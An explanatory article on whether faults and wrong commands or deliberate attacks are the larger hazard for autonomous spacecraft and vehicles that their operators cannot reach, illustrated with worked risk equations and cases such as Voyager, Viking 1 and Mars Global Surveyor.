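# Loss of control or attack: which hazards dominate for autonomous machines beyond human communication

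## What can go wrong with a machine that its operators cannot reach?

Autonomous machines work without a person steering them from moment to moment. Some work where no person could steer them: a probe beyond the planets, a survey vehicle under the sea, a drone over a front line where the other side jams the radio. Owners lose some of these machines, and some do damage before anyone can stop them. A machine may fail without anyone intending it, through a fault, a bad instruction or a bad decision. An outsider may also break into it, deceive it, seize it or cut it off. Protecting against either hazard uses money, weight and computing power that are then unavailable for the other, so it matters which does more harm.

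### Four kinds of silence

Distance alone can put a machine out of reach, because no signal travels faster than light. Mars is roughly 55 million to 400 million kilometres from Earth, depending on the planets' positions in their orbits, so a radio command takes about 3 to 22 minutes to arrive. Voyager 1, a probe launched in 1977, is now the most distant human-made object. NASA put it one light-day from Earth, or 25.9 billion kilometres, on 18 November 2026. A command now takes 24 hours to reach it, so operators wait 48 hours for a reply.

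Matter in the way can block radio at any distance. Seawater absorbs it so strongly that the frequencies satellites use fade out within centimetres of the surface, and even the very low frequencies navies use to contact submarines reach only some tens of metres down. A planet blocks radio completely, so a lander facing away from Earth has to wait for the ground under it to turn back, which takes a long time on a slowly rotating planet. *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Amini, Azari and colleagues, 2020), a paper written largely at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes a proposed Mercury lander that would have to work at night for six weeks without ground contact.

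Other gaps in contact occur because missions have to share antenna time. NASA communicates with its distant spacecraft through the Deep Space Network, a set of large antennas at three sites around the world. The Voyager team listens to Voyager 1 every day but sends commands only once a week, and between listening sessions it cannot tell whether the probe is healthy.

An enemy can also cut off communication by jamming, which overwhelms a radio signal with noise. Jamming has cut the control links of drones on both sides of the war in Ukraine. Planners can program a machine for the gaps in contact caused by its orbit, depth or antenna schedule, because they know these before it leaves. They can't know when a jammer will switch on or for how long, and its operator will try to choose the worst moment for the machine.

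### The contact gap

The contact gap is the time between the start of a problem and the earliest point at which help from the operators can arrive. Signal delay is only part of it. News of the problem has to reach the operators, and somebody has to be listening. Engineers then have to work out what happened and what to send, and wait for a free antenna before the command can begin its trip to the machine.

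A signal takes 48 hours to travel to Voyager 1 and back. On the routine schedule, up to a day can also pass before the next listening session and up to a week before the next command session. A command to correct a fault could therefore arrive up to ten days after the fault occurs, even with no time allowed for diagnosis. Diagnosis can take far longer. In November 2023 the probe began sending a carrier signal, the radio tone that normally conveys data, with no usable data on it. *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a NASA statement that engineers restored normal science operations by June 2024. The repair took about seven months, although a signal's round trip took less than two days. A similar fault appeared on 14 November 2026, and NASA was still diagnosing it on 27 November.

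A gap in communication becomes dangerous only when it lasts longer than the problem takes to become irreversible. Voyager 1 could wait seven months because the 2023 fault caused data loss but did not destroy the probe. A lander reaches the ground about seven minutes after entering the Martian atmosphere, and on most dates the first sign of trouble would reach Earth after the crash.

Amini and colleagues compare the time communication takes with the time the machine has to respond to events. Where communication is slower, they argue, commands planned in advance cannot assure safe control, and the machine needs to make decisions on board. One of their examples is NASA's Deep Impact mission, whose impactor had to strike a comet 7 kilometres across at 10 kilometres a second. At that speed, it travelled more than eighty times the comet's width in a minute. Nobody on the ground could determine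 the comet's exact size, shape and orbit beforehand, so the impactor did its own navigation. A stored sequence of commands might have been enough if the comet had been thoroughly predictable, and many earlier missions relied on that kind of prediction.

Many cases fall between a harmless delay and a lost machine. Dawn, a probe with electric engines that had to thrust almost continuously, missed four days of thrust on its way to the dwarf planet Ceres, which delayed its first planned orbit there by 26 days. Amini and colleagues cite a projection that a seven-day interruption could have caused a delay of about 50 days. Each lost day of thrust thus meant a delay of six or seven days, although the spacecraft was unharmed.

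### Loss of operational control and external attack

Loss of operational control means that the operators can no longer make the machine do what they intend because of a fault, a mistaken command or the machine's own decisions, with no outsider involved. An external attack is a deliberate act by an outsider against the machine or its support, such as the control centre and antennas. Attacks include intrusion, in which the outsider gains access to the machine's computers or the systems that command it, as well as jamming, spoofing (false signals that a receiver accepts as real), capture and destruction.

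Losing contact with a machine does not by itself mean that it is out of control or under attack. A probe that follows its plan while behind a planet is doing what its operators intend, though they temporarily cannot change its course.

Environmental damage from radiation, ice or drifting debris counts as loss of operational control because nobody intends it. A collision also counts unless somebody arranged it. Radiation around Jupiter repeatedly sent NASA's Galileo probe into safe mode, a reduced state in which a spacecraft maintains power, temperature and radio reception while it waits for instructions. The operators lost control immediately, and Amini and colleagues credit the onboard software with holding the probe at an angle that protected its instruments from heat and cold.

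Suppose that jamming cuts a drone's link and the drone then flies into a hillside because its programmers wrote a poor procedure for a lost link. Under the definitions used here, the crash counts as an external attack because an outsider's deliberate act set it off, even though better programming would have saved the drone. Engineers still have to prepare for the two hazards separately. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a workshop series on trustworthy autonomous systems, that an argument for a system's safety is useful only within its stated context, which includes its fault model (what may break) and its threat model (what an opponent may do). A system that can withstand everything in one model is not guaranteed to withstand anything in the other.

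Loss of control and an attack can look the same to a machine's operators. Imagine an uncrewed survey vehicle, the Petrel, that spends months under water off a coast and surfaces every 12 hours to report and receive orders by satellite. On the fortieth day it misses its noon call, and the staff have no other evidence of what happened. The battery may have died, leaving the Petrel on the seabed. An operator may have set the surfacing interval to 120 hours instead of 12 the evening before, in which case the vehicle is working properly and following its instructions. Or an intruder may have broken into the institute's computers and sent the Petrel to a meeting point 40 kilometres away, and may now be hoisting it onto a boat.

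The operators' best response depends heavily on the cause. If the vehicle is on the seabed with a dead battery, a command probably cannot help. The typing error will correct itself in five days if the Petrel hits nothing before then. The theft could have been reversed until the vehicle reached the boat, but only if somebody suspected it. Checking the command log on shore would reveal the typing error within minutes, and also the intruder, unless the intruder had altered the log. A falling battery voltage in the last few reports would suggest a fault, though anyone in control of the vehicle's software could forge the reading. Much of the remaining evidence is aboard the missing vehicle.

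The Deep Space Network could not detect Voyager 1's signal at two scheduled sessions 24 hours apart, on 18 and 19 October 2026. The signal returned on 20 October, before the team had sent any troubleshooting commands. One group of thrusters had gone offline and the backups had turned on, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026). Fault protection, the onboard software and hardware that detect faults and respond without waiting for operators, made the switch. At the end of the month, engineers were still investigating why contact had failed.

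Engineers have more evidence about a fault when a spacecraft falls only partly silent. When Voyager 1's data stopped in November, its carrier signal still arrived, which indicated that the antenna pointed at Earth and the transmitter worked. IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone* reports that NASA therefore suspected the computer that gathers and formats the data.

### What a machine may decide alone

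What a machine can do while out of contact depends on which decisions its designers have authorised it to make. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) sets out a six-step scale modelled on those used in the car and aircraft industries.

| Level | What the spacecraft may do alone | What the ground keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Enter safe mode when something goes wrong | All analysis and every other action |
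| 1 | Monitor its own condition and surroundings, and report them | All commands |
| 2 | Identify faults, forecast risks and devise remedies | The decision to start any remedy |
| 3 | Carry out those remedies; draft plans for the mission | Approval of mission plans |
| 4 | Make and carry out mission plans, then report | Regular monitoring and a share in setting the mission's parameters |
| 5 | Set the mission's parameters as well | Occasional oversight |

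For a machine out of contact, the step from Level 2 to Level 3 makes the largest difference. Up to Level 2, a spacecraft with a fault can enter safe mode until operators respond, which helps only if the fault can wait until contact resumes. At Level 3, it may act on the fault without approval.

Operators send detailed lists of commands to spacecraft at the low end of the autonomy scale, but at the high end they send goals and strategies and the spacecraft works out the steps. A wrong instruction should therefore affect more of a highly autonomous machine's actions, whether a tired operator or an intruder sent it. Greater autonomy reduces the need for timely help, but it does not remove either hazard.

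Baker and Phillips intend their levels for explaining spacecraft to lawmakers and the public, and they regard autonomy itself as a continuous range. A machine can have wide freedom in one task and almost none in another. The Mars rover Curiosity can choose rocks for its laser by itself, but people on Earth still set its scientific goals. Amini and colleagues report that the rover hit the preferred kind of outcrop 93 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for blind targeting.

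The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) has a separate scale, whose lowest level, E1, resembles Level 0. GMV's *Autonomy in Space Systems* summarises E1 as ground control executing the mission, with limited onboard capability for safety. The current ECSS standard on the subject, *Space segment operability* (2025), covers the onboard functions that keep an uncrewed spacecraft operable in any normal or "predefined contingency situation", but leaves open what happens in an emergency nobody defined beforehand.

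Caution has kept most missions from using much autonomy. Amini and colleagues complain that planetary missions rarely use even autonomous functions already proven in flight, and they blame institutional culture. Some proposed missions would have little choice but to rely on autonomy. Intrepid, a proposed lunar rover, would have to cover 1,800 kilometres in four years, with people intervening at most once every 6 to 16 kilometres.

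Delegating authority to a machine is different from losing control of it. A Level 5 spacecraft that picks its own targets remains under operational control as long as its operators can redirect it when contact allows. If it picks targets they would forbid and they cannot redirect it, they have lost control, even if every component works.

### Three meanings of "dominate"

One hazard can dominate another by occurring more often, by doing more harm each time, or by doing more expected harm per year. These measures can rank the hazards differently. In an invented example, a fleet of survey vehicles has five faults a year, which cost $1 million each on average. Attacks occur once in ten years and cost $40 million each, because the intruder disables the whole fleet. Faults are fifty times as frequent, but an attack does forty times as much harm. Expected harm per year is the yearly frequency multiplied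 by the average harm, which is $5 million for faults and $4 million for attacks.

For anyone dividing a budget between protection against loss of control and protection against attack, the dominant hazard is the one with the larger expected harm per year of operation. In this fleet, that is loss of operational control, by a narrow margin. If the cost of an attack rose to $60 million, attack would become the dominant hazard, even if neither hazard became more or less frequent. The harm must also include what the machine does to other people, which may far exceed the machine's price.

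A count of past incidents measures only their frequency, and does so poorly when they are rare. If attacks on the hypothetical fleet occur independently at an average rate of one every ten years, its owner has more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none in a decade. The owner could then accurately report that faults had caused every loss, even though the hazard from attacks could be almost as large as the hazard from faults, or larger.

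## How can accidents and attacks be compared on one scale?

Accidents, such as a dead battery, and attacks, such as the theft of a vehicle, can be compared by their expected harm per year. An analyst can estimate this by tracing each hazard from its first event to the harm it causes and multiplying the probabilities of each step.

### Two equations

A fault costs the owner a machine only if fault protection does not fix the problem on board and help from the operators then comes too late. Hence:

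*Yearly harm from faults = faults per year × chance that onboard recovery fails × chance that the damage is final before help arrives × cost of a loss*

Wrong commands and bad decisions by the machine count as faults here. The matching equation for attacks is:

*Yearly harm from attacks = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × chance that the operators cannot recover × cost of a loss*

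*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattack that use nearly the same formula. They multiply the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage, which gives an expected economic loss per year. Because these quantities are uncertain, the models give each one a range of values and draw from the ranges many times to show how widely the result varies.

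The longer the contact gap, the more likely a fault's damage is to become irreversible before help arrives. Suppose an unrepaired fault has the same chance of becoming irreversible in every hour, however long it has already lasted. The time until the damage is irreversible then has an exponential distribution. If its mean is m and the contact gap is T, the chance of irreversible damage before help arrives is 1 − exp(−T/m). For gaps much shorter than m, this is close to T/m, so doubling the gap nearly doubles the chance. The chance is 63 percent when the gap equals m and 95 percent when it is three times m, so lengthening the gap further makes little difference.

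### A worked example

This example uses an imaginary probe and invented numbers. The probe has one fault a year, and its fault protection handles all but 5 percent of faults. An unhandled fault takes ten days on average to become final. Outsiders try to take over the probe twice a year. One attempt in a hundred succeeds, and the operators fail to recover from half of the successful ones, which makes 0.01 final attacks a year. A final fault and a final attack each mean the loss of one probe.

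With a contact gap of one day, faults cause the loss of 0.0048 probes a year, about half the loss from attacks. With a gap of 30 days, faults cause the loss of 0.0475 probes a year, nearly five times the loss from attacks. The two hazards cause equal losses at a gap of about 2.2 days.

If a hijacking does five times as much harm as a plain loss, because the hijacker uses the probe against other people, attacks do as much harm each year as losing 0.05 probes. Faults cannot do more harm than this, however long the gap between contacts, because only 0.05 faults a year get past the fault protection. If a hijacking did only four times as much harm as a plain loss, faults would still become the dominant hazard at gaps longer than about 16 days.

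These figures assume that the attack rate stays constant as contact becomes rarer. That is doubtful for an intruder who works through the control centre, who can reach the probe only when the operators can. The last column of the table instead assumes that attempts fall in proportion to the number of sessions, and that the contact gap equals the interval between sessions. All figures are in lost probes a year.

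| Contact gap | Faults | Attacks, same cost as a fault | Hijackings, five times the cost | Hijackings, five times the cost, attempts fall with contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.0048 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 days | 0.0130 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0167 |
| 10 days | 0.0316 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 30 days | 0.0475 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0017 |

If attempts fall with contacts, faults overtake hijackings at about 3.4 days, even though each hijacking still does five times the harm.

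An implant hidden in the probe before launch (a supply-chain compromise) does not depend on contact. Its maker can set it to act on a certain date or at a certain position, so rarer contact sessions do not reduce the hazard. They may increase it, because operators take longer to notice and respond. If the implant's damage takes time to become final in the same way as a fault's, both hazards include the factor 1 − exp(−T/m). A longer contact gap then multiplies both by the same amount and does not change which is larger.

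The exponential curve is an assumption. If every unhandled fault instead drained the battery in exactly ten days, it would destroy the probe whenever the gap was longer than that and do no lasting harm otherwise. With equal losses per event, faults would then overtake attacks at a gap of ten days instead of 2.2.

### Attackers choose their targets and their moment

Attackers look for weak targets, whereas radiation strikes probes regardless of how well they are protected. The number of attempted attacks on a machine therefore depends on how well its owner defends it, how well other owners defend theirs, and what an attacker could gain.

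Estimating an attack's chance of success also requires knowing how patient the attacker is. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) describe an attacker who waits until the chance of success passes some threshold. A patient attacker sets a high threshold, and so attacks less often and succeeds more often.

Waiting for the right moment especially helps an attacker when the machine has contact at known times. Suppose a machine has one command session a week, and again that damage takes ten days on average to become final. A fault can begin at any point in the week, so the average chance that its damage becomes final before the next session is 28 percent. An attacker who causes the same damage just after a session has the full seven days, which raises the chance to 50 percent.

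Ear (2025), in the dissertation *Towards Principled Analysis and Mitigation of Space Cyber Risks*, suggests that attackers may not have learned the weaknesses of space systems because the hardware and software are unusual and the systems go long periods without a connection. He expects attackers to learn them eventually, and if he is right, a low attack rate in the past is weak evidence about the future. AI could speed this up. Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI systems available at the time of their work raised the risk in seven of their nine scenarios, with no single factor accounting for the increase. The experts they consulted disagreed much more about AI's effect on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about its effect on the chance of success. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

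### What a record without attacks can prove

An owner whose machines have never been attacked still has some evidence about the attack rate. If attacks occur independently at a constant rate of r per machine-year, the chance of no attacks in n machine-years is exp(−rn), which falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one attack would exceed 95 percent. The owner can therefore put a 95 percent upper limit of about 3/n on the rate.

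Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is best known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications. The formula is an approximation when it is applied to a proportion of operations instead of a rate over time, and the paper gives it for series of more than 30 operations.

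The owner of the imaginary probe would need 300 machine-years without a successful and final attack to show that such attacks happen less than 0.01 times a year. If losses from attacks and faults are equally bad, showing that attacks do less harm than faults would take about 63 machine-years without such an attack when the contact gap is 30 days. It would take about 630 when the gap is one day, because faults then do so little harm.

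The rule assumes that the owner would have recognised an attack. In 1998 the US-German satellite RoSat permanently damaged its X-ray sensor by turning it towards the Sun. Ear writes that a cyberattack on the NASA centre that controlled RoSat is confirmed, but that it is debatable whether an attack caused the malfunction. It is therefore unclear whether RoSat should be counted among satellites damaged by intruders.

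An upper limit is also a poor substitute for a best estimate. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose the estimate 2/(5n) for comparing risks when one of them has produced no events. After 300 machine-years, that gives 0.0013 a year, while the upper limit is 0.01. Their example is a hospital that had no preventable deaths among its next 50 sepsis patients after changing its treatment, in a country where 1 percent of cases ended in such a death. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 6 percent, but their formula gives an estimate of 0.8 percent, and they conclude that the change reduced the risk. This is weak evidence, because even at a 1 percent rate the chance of no preventable deaths among 50 patients is about 60 percent.

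*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper limits in later decisions may backfire. An owner who entered the highest plausible rate for attacks but the average rate for faults would bias the budget towards security. The article recommends starting from a prior, an estimate based on whatever else is known, and adjusting it as evidence comes in. Choosing a prior is difficult for new kinds of machine. Goldfrank (2022), in *Cyber risks in networked autonomous systems*, notes that decision-makers lack both exhaustive statistics on autonomous unmanned vehicles and similar systems from which to derive priors, and uses simulations instead.

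### One cause, many losses

Ten identical machines that run for 30 years add up to 300 machine-years, but the rule of three applies to all 300 only if they are independent. The machines may share software, a control centre and a password. If one intrusion would disable all ten, the owner has observed one fleet for 30 years, and the upper limit is 0.1 fleet-wide attacks a year. At that limit, the expected loss is one machine a year, ten times as much as if the machines were independent.

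When one cause disables many machines, or all the backups in one machine, together, engineers call it a common-mode failure. Faults can cause such failures too, for instance when operators send the same defective software update to a whole fleet. Suppose each of ten machines has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year. The expected loss is 0.1 machines a year whether they fail separately or together. If they always fail together, the owner has a 1 in 100 chance of losing the entire fleet that year, while the chance of ten independent failures is negligible. An owner who could replace one machine but not ten should count the loss of the fleet as more than ten times the loss of one machine.

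A shared weakness also gives attackers more reason to try, because a method that works on one machine works on the rest with little extra effort. Larger uniform fleets should therefore attract more attempts. If the machines are connected, the attacker may not need to reach each one. *Comparison of risk analysis approaches for analyzing emergent misbehavior in autonomous systems* (Kaloudi and Li, 2021) describes a hypothetical drone swarm in which an attacker feeds false data to some sensors. The swarm then estimates its own state incorrectly and issues wrong control commands, and the drones' dependence on one another can amplify the error.

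### Trees and control loops

Both equations require a list of the ways a machine can be lost. Engineers have several methods for making one that covers faults and attacks together.

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event at the top and branches down into its causes. At an AND-gate, all the causes below must occur, while at an OR-gate any one is enough. Attack trees have the same structure, with an attacker's steps at the bottom, and an attack-fault tree combines the two. In an example from *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026), a drone can crash into a person because a rotor is damaged or because the drone leaves its intended path. It may leave its path because of a miscalculation or because messages do not reach it, and an attacker can block those messages by flooding the drone with others.

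Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021) explain in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, a survey of 14 joint methods, that an OR-gate requires different arithmetic for faults and attacks. If two independent faults have chances of 30 and 20 percent, the chance that at least one occurs is 44 percent. If two attack routes have those chances of success, analysts usually enter 30 percent, because the attacker picks the better route. Eliminating the 30 percent fault lowers the risk by 24 percentage points, but eliminating the 30 percent attack route lowers it by only 10, because the attacker switches to the other route.

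A tree can help find gaps in defences even without probabilities. In *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees*, Soltani, Diale and colleagues (2025) drew one for a cloud-based ground segment, the part of a space system on Earth through which operators command a spacecraft. They listed 22 minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of faults and attack steps that cause the top event, and found no defence for six of them. Multi-factor authentication blocks one set that combines a username, a password and a human error, but human error alone is also a cut set and has no defence. Without probabilities, the tree could not show whether faults or attacks would do more harm.

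In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts start from the losses an owner cannot accept and look for control actions that could lead to them. A controller may give a harmful command, omit a necessary one, give one at the wrong time, or stop an action too late or too soon. STPA-Sec, the security extension, uses the same steps and adds deliberate causes only at the end. For the Petrel, the imaginary survey vehicle that missed its noon call, an analyst would identify late surfacing as unsafe and then look for possible causes, such as a typing error, corrupted memory or an intruder at the institute. A fixed limit on the time between surfacings could protect against all three, as long as an intruder could not change it. The method does not estimate probabilities, so it cannot identify the dominant hazard.

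Comparisons of these methods mostly look at which problems analysts find with them. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) describes Wei and Madnick's study of software updates sent to cars by radio. Analysts identified more hazards with STPA-Sec than with CHASSIS, another joint method, but CHASSIS was better for following information through its life cycle. The paper also says that STPA-Sec is not effective at finding information problems that do not affect safety. For a probe, these could include the theft of its scientific data. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) says that STPA-Sec gives a better view of people and organisations, while CHASSIS looks more closely at what attackers might do.

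In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016), 21 students applied STPA and two older methods, including fault trees, to train doors, anti-lock brakes and a collision-avoidance system. The experiment covered only safety. The students found a wider range of safety requirements with STPA. Its developers had claimed that it takes less time, but Abdulkhaleq and Wagner concluded that it takes analysts with little experience longer.

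Kaloudi and Li assessed how well four joint methods suited their drone swarm. STPA-SafeSec, a relative of STPA-Sec, suited interactions and feedback between drones but could not handle uncertainty. Bayesian networks, which connect events by conditional probabilities, handled uncertainty well, but Kaloudi and Li considered them unable to estimate how likely one component's failure is to depend on another's. An analyst needs to handle uncertainty and estimate this dependence to quantify a fleet-wide failure.

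Kolb and colleagues concluded that researchers still poorly understand how safety and security interact. None of the 14 methods came with a new measure for this interaction, and nobody had tried them on a large case. Their running example is a locked door, which keeps out burglars but traps people in a fire. A probe that accepted simple, unprotected commands in safe mode would pose the same dilemma, since it would be easier both for its operators to rescue and for an intruder to hijack. An analyst who fills in the two equations separately would miss that a change that improves recovery from faults may also raise an attacker's chance of success.

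### Should an attack have a probability at all?

Brown and Cox argue that multiplying the probability of an attack by its chance of success and its consequences can mislead even a well-informed defender. They were responding to Ezell and colleagues, who saw no fundamental difference between estimating the probability of an attack and that of a natural event or an engineering failure. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because he expects them to be defended, and the bottom two, because they seem unlikely to work. He carries out the middle one, so the ranking is wrong because he knew about it. If he instead carried out whichever attack the experts ranked first, even a random ranking would turn out to be right.

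Keeping the estimates secret does not solve the problem. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who can carry out either attack A, with a 30 percent chance of success, or attack B, with a 60 percent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths from a successful attack to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000. A defender using a conventional analysis would expect attack B and protect only against that. But this overlooks what the attacker may learn before choosing. Suppose he can find out whether B would work. There is a 40 percent chance that it would not, and he would then turn to A. Protecting only against B would save 540,000 lives on average, while protecting against both would save 576,000.

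They recommend that defenders consider a range of possible attack probabilities and choose the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. One reply is that intelligence analysts can take attackers' knowledge into account when estimating probabilities. In a rejoinder, Brown and Cox call this potentially "worse than useless" when attackers know things that the analysts do not. But they accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn, for example with decision trees or game trees.

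Murray and colleagues defend numerical estimates because publishing them lets experts see exactly where they disagree. Estimates also have a practical use, since an owner who divides a budget between fault protection and security acts on some belief about how common attacks are, whether or not anyone writes it down.

A range may be enough for that decision. Suppose we know only that successful and final attacks on the imaginary probe happen somewhere between once in 500 years and once in 20, and that they cause the same loss as faults. With a contact gap of 30 days, faults dominate unless such attacks happen more often than about once in 21 years, so faults dominate over nearly the whole range. With a gap of one day, the threshold is about once in 210 years, which is well inside the range, so the owner cannot tell which hazard is larger without learning more about the attackers.

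## How do faults and wrong commands end missions that are out of contact?

Because help from the operators may come too late, designers give a spacecraft a series of automatic responses to faults and wrong commands. The early ones repair a particular part, while the later ones keep the spacecraft from being lost without identifying what went wrong.

### From a bad reading to safe mode

To detect faults, onboard software compares voltages, temperatures, rotation rates and other readings with limits that engineers set before launch. Radiation or electrical noise can corrupt a single reading, so the software usually responds only if a reading stays out of range for a set number of checks. A watchdog timer detects faults in the computer itself. A program has to reset this timer every few seconds, and if the program fails to do so, a separate circuit restarts the computer.

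The software then has to find the faulty part, a step engineers call isolation. Suppose a gyroscope shows the spacecraft turning while the star tracker, a camera that works out direction from star patterns, shows it holding still. A third instrument can show which of them is wrong. Without one, the software can only try the alternatives in an order engineers chose beforehand. Once it has identified a part as faulty, it switches to the backup. Cheap spacecraft often carry no backups, so their software can only turn the part off and on again.

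If none of this works, or if the fault threatens power or temperature, the spacecraft enters safe mode. It stops its planned commands, turns off its instruments, points its solar panels at the Sun and usually switches to an antenna with a broad beam, which does not need exact aim. A broad beam spreads the signal thinly, so a distant probe can send data only very slowly. Safe mode works without a diagnosis of the fault, but only if the spacecraft can still turn, draw power and receive commands.

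Stopping everything is a sensible default for a coasting spacecraft, but it can be disastrous during a burn to enter orbit, because a probe that stops braking too early may fly past the planet. The European-Japanese probe BepiColombo had a mild version of this problem at Mercury on 21 November 2026. When contact resumed after a planned silence, controllers found the probe in safe mode. A software glitch had ended the burn early, according to ESA's *BepiColombo safely in Mercury orbit despite unexpected challenge*. *Distant Spacecraft Near Mercury Hit by Outage* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the burn achieved only about 77 percent of the planned change in velocity. The probe still reached a stable orbit. It had approached more slowly than planetary missions usually do, which probably made the shortfall easier to survive.

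### When commands stop arriving

A spacecraft that receives no commands cannot distinguish a failed receiver from a period when nobody is sending. To handle this, a command-loss timer counts down from a set number of days and resets whenever the spacecraft accepts a command. If the timer reaches zero, the software treats the spacecraft's own equipment as the likely cause. It may restart the computer and then try the backup receiver, another antenna or the backup computer in turn.

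NASA's *CAPSTONE to Test Technologies After Recovery from Communications Issue* (2023) reports that CAPSTONE, a small probe near the Moon, became unable to receive commands on 26 January 2023, although it stayed on course and kept sending data. Its operators could do nothing for 11 days, until the timer ran out on 6 February and restarted the spacecraft, which cleared the problem. When a restart can clear a fault, the length of the timer, rather than the contact gap, effectively determines how long the fault lasts.

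A restart does not help if the hardware is broken. ICON, a NASA satellite that studied the upper atmosphere, stopped communicating in November 2022. Its eight-day timer should have reset its systems, but contact did not return. This Week in Amateur Radio's *NASA loses contact with ICON spacecraft* (2022) reports that engineers suspected the electronics or the radio but had little information to narrow down the cause.

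The timer has to be longer than the longest planned gap between commands, or the spacecraft will interrupt healthy operations to repair a receiver that works. But a timer of several days does not help with a fault that drains the battery in several hours.

A spacecraft that has lost its orientation must find Earth before it can use a narrow antenna beam. It usually looks for the Sun first, because simple sensors can detect the Sun and its solar panels need the light. The star tracker then supplies the full orientation, and a stored table of planetary positions gives the direction of Earth. If the star tracker does not work, the spacecraft can rotate slowly around the line to the Sun with its antenna tilted away from that line, so that the beam sweeps across Earth once per turn. Earth can be more than 40 degrees from the Sun as seen from Mars, but never more than about 2 degrees from it as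 seen from Neptune's distance, so a probe that far out can point its antenna almost at Earth by pointing it at the Sun.

### How often spacecraft enter safe mode

Travis Imken of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and colleagues collected records of 240 safe-mode entries by 21 interplanetary spacecraft, beginning with Galileo, launched in 1989. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019) fitted probability curves to these records in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*. Entries are 245 days apart on average and recovery takes an average of 56 hours, so a typical spacecraft spends about 1 percent of its time recovering from safe mode.

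About three-quarters of recoveries from safe mode end within 72 hours, but the best-fitting curve puts about 5 percent in a separate cluster at around nine days. Safe-mode entries also bunch together. The curve fitted to the time between entries gives about a 16 percent chance of another entry within 30 days of the last one, compared with 12 percent for a constant rate with the same average. The analysis leaves out cascades, in which one entry sets off the next, so real entries may bunch more than this.

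Pujari and colleagues used the curves to simulate a proposed six-year Mars orbiter that would have a contact session every three days on its way there. In 99.7% of the simulated missions, the orbiter was out of action for at most 82 to 85 days in total, depending on the model.

These figures measure how often safe mode begins, which is close to the first factor in the equation for yearly harm from faults. They are little help in estimating the second factor, the chance that onboard recovery fails, because a spacecraft that is lost before it reaches safe mode does not appear in the dataset. Estimating that chance takes failure records from many satellites. The dataset sorts causes into environment, hardware, operations, software and unknown, with no category for attacks. If an intruder caused one of the 240 entries without anyone noticing, analysts would have filed it under one of those five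 categories.

### Commands that prevent their own correction

Operators can usually correct a wrong command by sending another, unless the first one has disabled the antenna, the radio or the power supply.

Viking 1 had worked on the surface of Mars for more than six years when controllers sent it new battery-charging software in November 1982. The software overwrote data that the lander used to point its antenna at Earth. Controllers guessed where the antenna was pointing and tried for months to reach the lander, without success.

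In 1988, while the Soviet probe Phobos 1 was on its way to Mars, a command sequence with one wrong character switched off its attitude control, the system that holds a spacecraft's orientation. By the usual account, the character started a routine meant only for ground tests, which engineers had left in permanent memory because removing it would have meant replacing the computer. The solar panels turned away from the Sun and the batteries ran down. The operators found out when the probe missed its next scheduled communication session in early September.

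Mars Global Surveyor, a NASA orbiter, was damaged five months after operators sent it a wrong command. NASA's review board reported in 2007 that in June 2006, operators trying to correct a mismatch between two copies of a setting had written to the wrong memory addresses, corrupting two unrelated settings. One limited how far a solar panel could turn, and the other aimed the main antenna at Earth in an emergency. On 2 November a routine command drove a panel against its stop. The software treated the panel as jammed and turned the spacecraft into a position where sunlight heated one of the batteries. The power software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging that battery. Both batteries probably ran down within about 12 hours, while the antenna was not pointed at Earth. Stahl (2026), in *NASA has lost a spacecraft around Mars. Is MAVEN gone for good?*, attributes the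 loss to a software malfunction, which is only part of the cause because the software was acting on settings that an operator's command had corrupted.

Voyager 2 survived a similar mistake. On 21 July 2023 a planned series of commands turned its antenna 2 degrees away from Earth, which cut off all communication with the probe, nearly 20 billion kilometres away. In early August, NASA's antennas picked up its faint carrier signal. The large antenna at Canberra then transmitted a command at the highest power available, telling the probe to turn its antenna back toward Earth. After 37 hours of signal travel, the team learned that it had worked.

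Voyager 2 and Viking 1 both had nuclear power, which gave the Voyager team time because the probe's electricity did not depend on which way it faced. The important difference was that the wrong command left Voyager 2 with two ways to regain contact. Its antenna was only slightly off target, so a strong enough signal could still reach the receiver. The probe also resets its orientation automatically several times a year, and the next reset, due on 15 October, should have restored contact even if the command from Canberra had failed. The command to Viking 1 had destroyed the data the lander needed to aim its antenna again.

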